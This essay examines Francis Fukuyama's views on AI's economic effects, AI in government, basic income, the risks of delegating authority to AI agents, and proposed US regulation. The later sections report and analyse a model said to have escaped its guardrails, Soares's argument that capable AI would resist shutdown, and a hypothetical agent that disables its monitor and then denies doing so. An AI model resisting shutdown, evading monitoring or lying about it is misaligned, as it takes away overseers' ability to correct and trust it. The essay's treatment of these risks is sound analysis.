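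The ratio could fall further, though, because value can grow without more material. A better diagnosis or program uses hardly more material than a bad one. Fukuyama conceded the point to Mounk, saying that most American wealth comes from people "sitting in front of computers" rather than working on materials. He therefore now expects AI to have a huge economic effect.

A more defensible form of his argument concerns what economists call weak links, tasks that hold back total output however well everything else goes. Suppose that 70 per cent of spending goes on computer work and 30 per cent on everything else, and that people cannot easily substitute one for the other (an elasticity of substitution of one half). If AI multiplied computer work by ten while the rest stayed the same, output would rise by a factor of 1 / (0.7/10 + 0.3), or about 2.7. Even unlimited computer work would raise output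 by a factor of only 3.3. The shares are illustrative, but they show how both sides could be partly right. A 3.3-fold rise equals more than twelve years of growth at 10 per cent a year, after which the physical economy would again limit growth.

Economists disagree mainly about how much work AI will take over. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) put the total gain in American productivity over ten years at under 1 per cent, on the assumption that AI would profitably take over only about 5 per cent of tasks. That now looks low. At the other extreme, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, examined growth of 30 per cent a year. Its central idea is that if AI can both write software and direct robots, factories can build more workers, and the physical 30 per cent in the example is no longer fixed.

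Fukuyama answers that the link between language models and the material world is the weakest part of the AI revolution. Mounk offered some support, recalling that in 2017 or 2018 he heard Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predict that robots would be building houses on the field outside the window within two years. Robots missed that deadline, but this is weak evidence of what they will eventually do. The better reply is that robots would relieve a shortage of labour but not of land, copper or planning permission.

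In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects the world, more than AI's capabilities do. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that spreading a disruptive technology may require new company structures, norms and laws. Unlike Fukuyama, they rely hardly at all on the planet running out of resources. They describe constraints that people can loosen, and they urge institutional reform. Mounk is more impatient with the doubters. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, he calls the Industrial Revolution a conservative comparison and thinks AI could end material scarcity.

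### Political intelligence and the civil service

Walker asked Fukuyama whether a superintelligence could design a better political order than liberal democracy. Fukuyama thought it unlikely, and said that mathematically minded people often misunderstand what intelligence is. A proof is valid everywhere, but a policy that works in China may fail in India, and one that works in one Indian state may fail in the next. Political intelligence, he said, is "completely contextual" and requires knowledge of a place's classes, traditions and culture. The best leaders also have experiences that let them empathise with people and see where their thinking will go wrong. He doubted that a computer could extract all this from its surroundings and weigh each part properly.

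Fukuyama's point about information may not stay true. A language model has probably been trained on more writing about Indian state politics than any professor has read. It lacks knowledge that nobody wrote down, but an AI working inside a ministry would have access to the files and the complaints. His other point, about authority, does not depend on how intelligent the machine is. If the computer recommends handing power to smart machines or smart oligarchs, he asked, "How are people going to take that?" Those who hold power will not want to give it up. He expects any future system to emerge through trial and error, as past ones did.

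The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led in early 2025. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* quotes an official who believed its ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". Fukuyama did not discuss that plan with Walker, but he did reject the theory behind DOGE. Musk held that bureaucrats had too much autonomy and had escaped the control of elected leaders. Fukuyama called this "180 degrees wrong". In his view, American officials follow too many rules, including thousands of pages on how to buy things like a desk or a computer, and would work better if they could use their own judgement.

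He also defends that judgement on democratic grounds. In an essay for the newsletter Can We Still Govern?, he argues that elected leaders cannot specify the thousands of daily decisions that keep a government running, and that voters should not want politicians to set interest rates. Officials with protected jobs can also refuse an improper order. Late in his first term, Trump signed an executive order, known as Schedule F, that would have removed that protection from tens of thousands of officials (The Signal, *Men in gray*, 2025). Joe Biden soon revoked it.

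Replacing officials with software would give a president more control than Schedule F does. A president who dismisses an official still has to find a willing successor, but could change a program just by giving it new instructions. Schneier and Sanders warn that widespread replacement would give executives "unilateral authority to instantaneously alter the behavior of the government". The Washington Examiner's *AI can help fix America’s quasi-deep state* proposes something close to this, with Trump using AI to cut the workforce and make sure that the remaining staff are loyal to him. It also recommends Singapore's civil service as a model, which fits poorly with the proposal on loyalty because Singapore selects its officials on merit.

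Officials could still use AI as a tool despite these limits. Under Biden, federal agencies were working on more than 2,000 uses of AI, including systems to assess disaster damage and spot fraudulent medical bills, according to Schneier on Security. These tasks mostly involve processing information, and a human can still decide whom to pay or prosecute. But AI could also entrench the problem that Fukuyama describes, because Congress has less reason to abolish the forms for buying a desk if a machine fills them in.

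DOGE is poor evidence for or against AI. Schneier on Security's *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) found that, by September 2025, DOGE had produced little savings and a good deal of consolidated power, but argued that another administration could use the same technology well.

Fukuyama thinks the deeper problem is a cycle that weakens state capacity, the government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. Citizens who distrust government won't pay for it, the underfunded government performs badly, and its failures confirm their distrust. In Jacobin's *Francis Fukuyama* (2026), he said that both left and right had fed this suspicion for decades. He told Mounk that ambitious young progressives once went to work for federal agencies but now join law firms that sue them. When Mounk pointed out how much SpaceX had achieved, Fukuyama granted that an innovative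 company can outperform an old contractor such as Boeing, but he still thought only a government could set and fund a goal like reaching Mars. He has some hope that the cycle can be broken, and believes the years after Trump may bring reforms of the civil service and of building permits that were previously out of reach (Bauer, 2026, *Francis Fukuyama Reflects on His Career and the Challenges Facing Liberal Democracy*).

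### Rule by the clever

Fukuyama thinks the same overvaluing of intelligence explains why some technology billionaires have turned against democracy. He told Walker that Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Musk were "edging towards" belief in a "technocratic aristocracy", in which smarter people have some intrinsic right to rule the rest. In his 2025 column he recalls a college friend who became an investor and has always admired people he considers "very smart", meaning good at mathematics and rich.

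The three men's own statements are more varied. Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, comes closest to the charge. He wrote in a 2009 essay for Cato Unbound that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. He now says that the technology industry's influence disperses entrenched "power centers". Andreessen, also a venture capitalist, defends markets in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) because prices carry information that no central authority has, and he scorns credentialed experts who want to run other people's lives. Musk justified DOGE as a way of returning power to elected leaders.

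Fukuyama is therefore describing an attitude he infers from their conduct more than a doctrine they all profess. Others infer the same attitude. Chitkara (2026), in *Our Straussian Techocracy*, thinks all three men believe they have superior judgement, which markets reward and politics punishes. The political philosopher Danielle Allen, in the Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing*, sees DOGE as an extreme vision of the role technology and its wealthiest leaders should have in the world. A person can praise decentralised markets and still expect to be obeyed when he takes over a government department, as Musk appeared to during his months at DOGE.

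Splice Today's *Francis Fukuyama Gets It Wrong Again* replies that he treats democracy as fragile. It argues that the industrial monopolists of the nineteenth century were more dominant than Musk, yet American democracy outlasted them, and the country then passed antitrust and labour laws. Speaking with Mounk, Fukuyama drew a gloomier lesson from the same history. Governments broke up Standard Oil, but AI rewards scale, and he is not sure that future governments will be strong enough to control the companies it enriches. The precedent shows that democracies can recover, though recovery took decades.

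In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fukuyama, Thiel, and the Revenge of the Last Man* (October 2026), the economist Benn Steil uses the billionaires as evidence against Fukuyama himself. In *The End of History and the Last Man*, Fukuyama had welcomed the pursuit of money partly because it kept restless, ambitious people "out of politics and the military". Thiel got rich and went into politics anyway, funding Trump, JD Vance and other Republicans. In 2012 Thiel told Fukuyama that the end of history seemed "very much true today", but by 2024 he was saying that the book had "got it completely wrong". Steil also accuses Fukuyama of presenting a passing remark about boredom as a warning that readers ignored.

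Steil is right that business has failed as an outlet for ambition. Fukuyama more or less agrees, since he told Walker that Trump and Musk were already intervening in politics out of megalothymia, the wish to be recognised as superior. In the original theory, wealth was a substitute for power, but a large enough fortune can buy power. Thiel's donations are weaker evidence of megalothymia. He attributes them to the rise of socialists in the Democratic Party, and he backed candidates who promised to deregulate technology, so self-interest would explain much of what he did.

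### Work, dignity and basic income

Many people who expect machines to do most work propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they have a job. Fukuyama told Walker that it "will never take off". He argued that people need recognition, or thymos, as well as money, and a salary shows them that others find their work useful. Speaking as an imagined worker, he said that being paid merely for existing "doesn't make me feel good as a human being".

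Basic income trials give this limited support. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found that 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years worked only an hour or two less each week than people who received $50 a month. Most of them evidently wanted to keep working, or knew that the payments would end. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, and they reported greater satisfaction with their lives than the comparison group, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that unearned money humiliates people. But employers still wanted workers during both trials, and no trial has tested how people feel when nobody needs their labour.

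The prediction that basic income will never be tenable also leaves out how much people's reaction to a payment depends on the reason for it. Alaska has sent its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue since 1982, and they regard it as their share of something they own. The sums are far too small to live on, but a dividend from AI companies might hurt people's pride less than welfare does.

Fukuyama also rejected Walker's premise that useful work could run out, arguing that human wants have no limit and that even billionaires get up in the morning to pursue something. Walker objected that AI might do the new work more cheaply, and Fukuyama replied only with more examples of expanding wants. But even if there is always more to do, employers may not pay humans to do it. By August 2026 he sounded much more worried. He told Mounk that people were understating the threat to service jobs and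 that AI's promoters were playing it down. He expected plumbers and electricians to still have work but people who work at computers to lose their livelihoods, and he thought the resulting inequality would be bad for democracy. He has not said what should replace their income if basic income cannot. By his own reasoning, people who moved to worse-paid jobs would also lose some recognition, a loss that unemployment statistics don't measure.

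The closest he comes to a remedy is learning to make things. He has built furniture, computers and robots for decades, mostly for pleasure, but he told Mounk that the more important benefit was independence from large technology companies. He fears that AI could produce a generation who "don't know how to do anything" without it, much as people who grew up with satellite navigation cannot read a map. He has noticed the effect in himself. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped him move his databases to better software, and he has since forgotten much of the programming he knew.

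Fukuyama extends the worry to whole countries. A good mechanic knows by feel how hard to turn a stuck bolt before its head strips. A country that sends such work abroad finds this tacit knowledge very hard to recover. He blames economists' concern for efficiency and a snobbery that treats escape from manual work as the mark of success. He said Germany and Japan kept more of these skills. Japan gives its finest craftsmen public honours, which by his account go to machinists as well as masters of the tea ceremony. Such honours recognise skill without relying on the market to price it, though a country can give them to only a few people.

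## Delegating power to AI: existential risk and regulation

Fukuyama delegated a small task when he had Claude move his databases, and he could check the result. He thinks AI becomes dangerous when companies and governments hand over larger decisions that nobody can check. Delegation means giving another party authority to decide and act on one's behalf, with some loss of control. Fukuyama had studied delegation in armies, factories and government agencies since the 1990s, and he eventually concluded from it that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

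### From the off switch to a slowdown

In August 2023 an audience member asked Fukuyama whether AI would speed up the decline of democracy. He named two dangers, as Fasting records in *Democracy and the AI Revolution*. Fakes would make people doubt everything they saw online, and targeted manipulation would become harder to detect because machines could change their approach as soon as people noticed it. He did not mention existential risk, meaning human extinction or humanity permanently losing control of its future. He regarded that as science fiction because he assumed people could always switch off a machine that ran wild.

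By the time he spoke to Walker in 2025, he thought the big question was whether people would let machines make life-and-death decisions, and he suspected that they would. Later in the interview he talked at length about how armies and factories delegate, but he didn't connect the two subjects until that June, in a Persuasion column. The column opens with the passage in RealClearBooks' *Delegation and Destruction* (2025). He first discusses misuse, such as the fake videos in his Instagram feed, raids on bank accounts and cyberattacks on infrastructure, then argues that the existential threat is real too. He says he came to appreciate the dangers as he learned more about AI's likely future, but the mechanism he describes comes from his own research on organisations. His doubts about explosive growth, published that October, are compatible with this argument, because an AI can misuse authority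 without transforming the economy.

In 2026 Fukuyama turned to remedies. His column "We Need an AI Regulator" appeared by mid-August. In September, in "Why I Changed My Mind About AI Risk", he supported regulation and a negotiated slowdown, and cited recent incidents involving AI systems. The change was less sudden than the title suggests, since he had called the threat real fifteen months earlier. He had now added a policy and actual cases to his theory.

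### The argument of 2025

Fukuyama's argument concerns agentic AI, which pursues a task through a series of its own actions instead of only answering questions. It has three premises:

1. An agent is useful only if it has authority to act. One that asks permission at every step saves little work.
2. Competition rewards those who give their agents more authority.
3. Control is hard to recover once an organisation depends on its agents.

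Fukuyama concludes that people will delegate too much to AI, a little at a time. That prediction is the subtitle of the podcast version, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*.

Suppose two insurers use the same agent to settle claims. The first has staff approve every decision, which limits the agent to 100 claims a day. The second drops the approvals and settles 1,000. If one decision in 100,000 is a disastrous mistake that a person would have caught, the second insurer will make such a mistake about every 100 days. Until then, it settles ten times as many claims as its rival, which puts the rival under pressure to drop its approvals too. Both then dismiss the staff who know how to settle claims by hand, after which neither can switch the agent off without closing its business.

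The first premise is hard to dispute. Jerry Kaplan, a veteran of the AI industry, attacked the second in a comment under the column at Persuasion. He wrote that "only a fool" would let an agent sign contracts or make arbitrary financial commitments, that agents were "pretty much nowhere yet", and that businesses would need ten to twenty years to absorb them. In October 2025 Fukuyama recommended Kaplan's predictions about robotaxis, so he evidently still valued Kaplan's judgement.

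Kaplan's timetable has not held up well. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, reports that by August 2026 Representative Ted Lieu was citing an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as a case of a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan still rejects the predictions of doom and disputes what such incidents prove. An escape like the one Lieu described fits Fukuyama's claim that companies give agents authority before they can supervise it well, but it does not by itself show that nobody could take the authority back.

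That makes the third premise the least certain. In May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs sold to one another. Regulators responded with rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Firms kept their programs, and people regained some control. But a stock exchange has an operator who can stop everyone at once, and a short pause does little harm. Neither is true in a war. Another reader at Persuasion argued that no president could assemble a cabinet fast enough to respond to hypersonic missiles and drone swarms, so governments would program the response in advance. The premise is much stronger in war, because a country that takes back control when its enemies don't may lose.

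### Where the comparison with officials fails

In a talk at Stanford on 3 April 2025, two months before the column, Fukuyama described delegation in economists' terms, according to the summary in CDDRL's *Rethinking Bureaucracy*. A principal, such as an elected leader, gives a task to an agent, such as a civil servant, and has to make sure the agent does what the principal wants. The principal cannot rely on detailed orders alone, because people lower down know things that people at the top do not. Fukuyama therefore draws performance against autonomy as an inverted U, because officials with too little autonomy cannot use what they know and those with too much escape control.

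In a 2013 article, which he described to Walker, Fukuyama argued that the right amount of authority to delegate rises with the capacity of the people who receive it. The staff of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, have doctorates in economics and can safely be given broad discretion. Airport security screeners have less education, so they get simple rules.

Applying this rule to AI is troubling because it would mean handing over more authority every time the models improve. The rule works for central bankers because their loyalty is not much in doubt, so only their competence varies. An AI, however, can be competent without being loyal. The 2025 column mentions both qualities, describing a subordinate "whose judgment and loyalty you trust", but competence is far easier to test than loyalty.

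Much of what keeps officials loyal has no obvious equivalent in software. Fukuyama stressed in the talk that audits and punishments are not enough, and that organisations also rely on trust, shared values and education. An official fears disgrace and has spent years among colleagues who would notice a change in her behaviour. Developers train models to follow norms, but a model that answers like a civil servant may not act like one in a situation its training did not cover. And while a bad official damages one office, thousands of offices may run copies of the same model and make the same mistake on the same day.

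Fukuyama's favourite examples of delegation are also less encouraging than they look. Under the German army's doctrine of *Auftragstaktik*, junior officers decide how to reach a goal their generals have set, but only after long training together. At Toyota, any worker on the assembly line could pull a cord to stop production. Misusing that power to halt work delays the factory, but companies mostly give AI agents the power to act, which can do far more harm. A safer design based on Toyota's would let many people and programs stop an agent but let few start one.

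Delegating to an AI agent has some advantages over delegating to a person. An employer can test the agent on thousands of simulated cases before giving it any authority, record everything it does, and withdraw it without a dismissal hearing. These advantages only help organisations that are willing to pay for the testing and read the records, and competition discourages both.

### Whether the danger needs hostile machines

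Kaplan also objected that AI systems cannot go rogue in the usual sense because they do not want anything. Fukuyama's argument does not depend on AI having desires, since the problem with the insurer's agent comes from the authority people have given it.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does expect machines to have aims of their own. He makes the case in his conversation with Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, without knowing what aims they are creating. Evolution gave humans a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but humans then invented sweeteners that supply none. A model could likewise behave well in training but pursue something else once it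 had more options. He argues that a sufficiently capable machine would resist its makers, because having more resources and not being switched off would help it achieve almost any aim.

Soares thus expects the off switch to fail because the AI will stop people from using it, while Fukuyama expects people not to want to use it, so their remedies differ. Limits on delegation will not be enough if Soares is right, because a capable AI could take authority that nobody gave it. If Fukuyama is right, even a perfectly obedient AI is dangerous when organisations compete to rely on it.

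A single incident would rarely settle the disagreement between Fukuyama and Soares. Suppose an agent is told to finish a job quickly, so it switches off the software that monitors it and later denies having done so. Fukuyama could read this as loose delegation, and Soares as an early sign of resistance.

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects both routes to catastrophe. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), he distinguishes AI safety, which he considers a reasonable concern, from AI doom. He wrote it after a heated exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, who had called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). Pinker had stated his basic objections in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he argued that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and does not itself supply a goal such as conquest.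 He also thought it implausible that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.

Pinker makes his point about goals in reply to Soares, who answers that training may supply harmful aims by accident. Pinker's point about testing is the one that matters for Fukuyama. It is persuasive about a single decision to hand over the world, which nobody is likely to make. The insurers instead test the agent well enough for claims under $1,000, then raise the limit.

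*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning from single organisations to society. Economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI replaces human labour and thought, economies and states depend less on people, and voting and consumer choice lose some of their force. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence without any abrupt takeover.

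Their paper supplies a step missing from Fukuyama's argument. Too much delegation explains accidents, even very large ones, but not, by itself, why humanity would fail to recover. The argument supports a permanent loss of control better than it supports extinction. Pinker could still reply that airlines compete fiercely and have become extraordinarily safe, but they did so under strict public regulation, so the example also supports Fukuyama's remedy.

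### An AI regulator

Fukuyama had proposed a technology regulator before. In *Our Posthuman Future* he wanted national institutions that could permit some uses of biotechnology and forbid others, and hoped that they would eventually work internationally. After he served on the President's Council on Bioethics, which could only advise, he and Franco Furger published *Beyond Bioethics* (2006). They called for a new federal agency, which Congress never created, to oversee assisted reproduction and embryo research. They drew on the example of Britain, where a public authority licenses both.

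By 2023 Fukuyama was less sure that anyone could police biotechnology. Inspectors and satellites can monitor nuclear weapons because a country needs large plants to make the fuel. But he told Fasting that a genetic engineering laboratory fits inside a shipping container and that high school students compete in using such laboratories. He thought regulators could do little more than give researchers standards to impose on themselves. AI falls between the two cases. Training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide, but anyone who gets a copy of a finished model can run it on much less hardware.

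Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, distinguishes the use of AI within a country, which governments already regulate, from the development of more capable systems at the global frontier, where ordinary regulation works poorly. Fukuyama's argument about delegation is mostly about use. It would justify rules on which decisions a bank or hospital may leave to an agent, who must be able to stop it, and how quickly the operator must report a failure. It supports slowing development less directly. The case for that rests on his older claim that institutions are slow to catch up with technology. He told Fasting that Europe went through 150 years of religious war before it reconciled itself to printing.

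Fukuyama's theory of bureaucracy sets demanding conditions for an AI regulator. The technology changes too fast for detailed rules, so the staff would need wide discretion, and under his theory they could have it only if they were as expert as the economists at the Federal Reserve. AI companies can pay such people far more than a government can. The agency would also need some, but not complete, independence. Fukuyama and Katherine Bersch identified five tools that politicians use to control American agencies, including appointing and removing officials. A president who can use all five freely will also control the regulator's decisions.

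The need for expertise makes it easier for companies to capture the agency, because most people who understand the newest models work for their developers or hope to. A reader at Persuasion objected to the regulator column on these grounds, writing that private interests had already captured the government "almost completely". Fukuyama's general answer to the problem of control is that professional norms and shared values restrain officials where formal rules cannot. That answer applies only in part here, because AI evaluation is a new profession and hasn't had the generations that central banking had to develop such norms. Many evaluators also learned the work at the companies they would have to judge.

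Misuse by a president is a more immediate worry. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company complied by disabling both models for every customer (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). Another reader at Persuasion feared that democracies would "internalize the logic of authoritarian governance" to control AI. Fukuyama's working group had planned to drop its middleware agency if Trump won in 2020, and the same reasoning seems to apply to an AI regulator now.

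He has an indirect reply in *Under Trump, You 'Petition The King'*, where he told Gardels that voters turn to leaders who ignore legal limits partly because liberal governments are so constrained by procedure. An agency that could act quickly within the law might make such leaders less attractive, though that could take decades. A better reply is that the June order came through export controls, without any AI regulator. Presidents already have crude powers over AI companies, and a law with published standards and a right of appeal could restrain those powers.

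The bills before Congress only partly do this. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on evaluations and on a power to block dangerous models, without setting binding federal safety standards for developers in general.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
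- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The other two proposals also include a power to block dangerous models, and all three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. The regulator would therefore have less protection from the president than the Federal Reserve has. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule fits Fukuyama's diagnosis best, because it makes careless delegation more expensive. In the insurers' case, the firm that dropped its checks did well because it paid for its mistakes only later. But the bill makes the developer liable, while the insurer decides how much authority to give the agent.

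Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran have proposed a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. thezvi reported that Lieu presented it as a response to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and to models with too few guardrails. A legal duty to maintain an off switch would help with Soares's problem if the switch worked, but it would do less about Fukuyama's, which is that nobody could accept the consequences of using it.

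### Slowing down without losing to China

In 2023 Fukuyama thought the main obstacle to regulation was international competition. He told Fasting that if Europe or America held back, China might pull ahead and use the technology against them, and that countries were stuck in this competition without a global scheme. His proposal for a negotiated slowdown answers this objection, because both sides would hold back together.

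Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that the choice is so stark. He calls the belief that a country gains security by removing safety rules the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that the national security dangers of AI call for stronger regulation. His argument is most convincing for rules on how AI is used. Requiring banks to test their AI agents does not obviously weaken the country against China, and may strengthen it by making the financial system less fragile. The argument is less convincing for a long pause in development, which a rival could exploit.

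Whether a deal is possible depends on how much each government fears a catastrophe. If each would most like to race while the other slows down, both will race, even though both would rather slow down together than race each other. Promises alone cannot solve this prisoner's dilemma. But if each fears a catastrophe enough to prefer a joint slowdown even to winning the race, neither has a reason to cheat as long as it can see that the other is complying. Fukuyama's change of mind about existential risk therefore matters for diplomacy too, but only if leaders in Washington and Beijing come to share it.

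In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States should use the threat of throttling, rather than shared fear, to get an agreement that binds both countries. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it might also convince Beijing that America wants to keep it behind, an outcome it would refuse to accept.

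A slowdown would be easier to verify than limits on delegation. Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, though they would also need to know what the computers were doing. They could not easily see how much authority an army had given to models it already possessed, and the army would not want to show them. Both countries could therefore comply with a treaty on training while they kept handing military decisions to machines.
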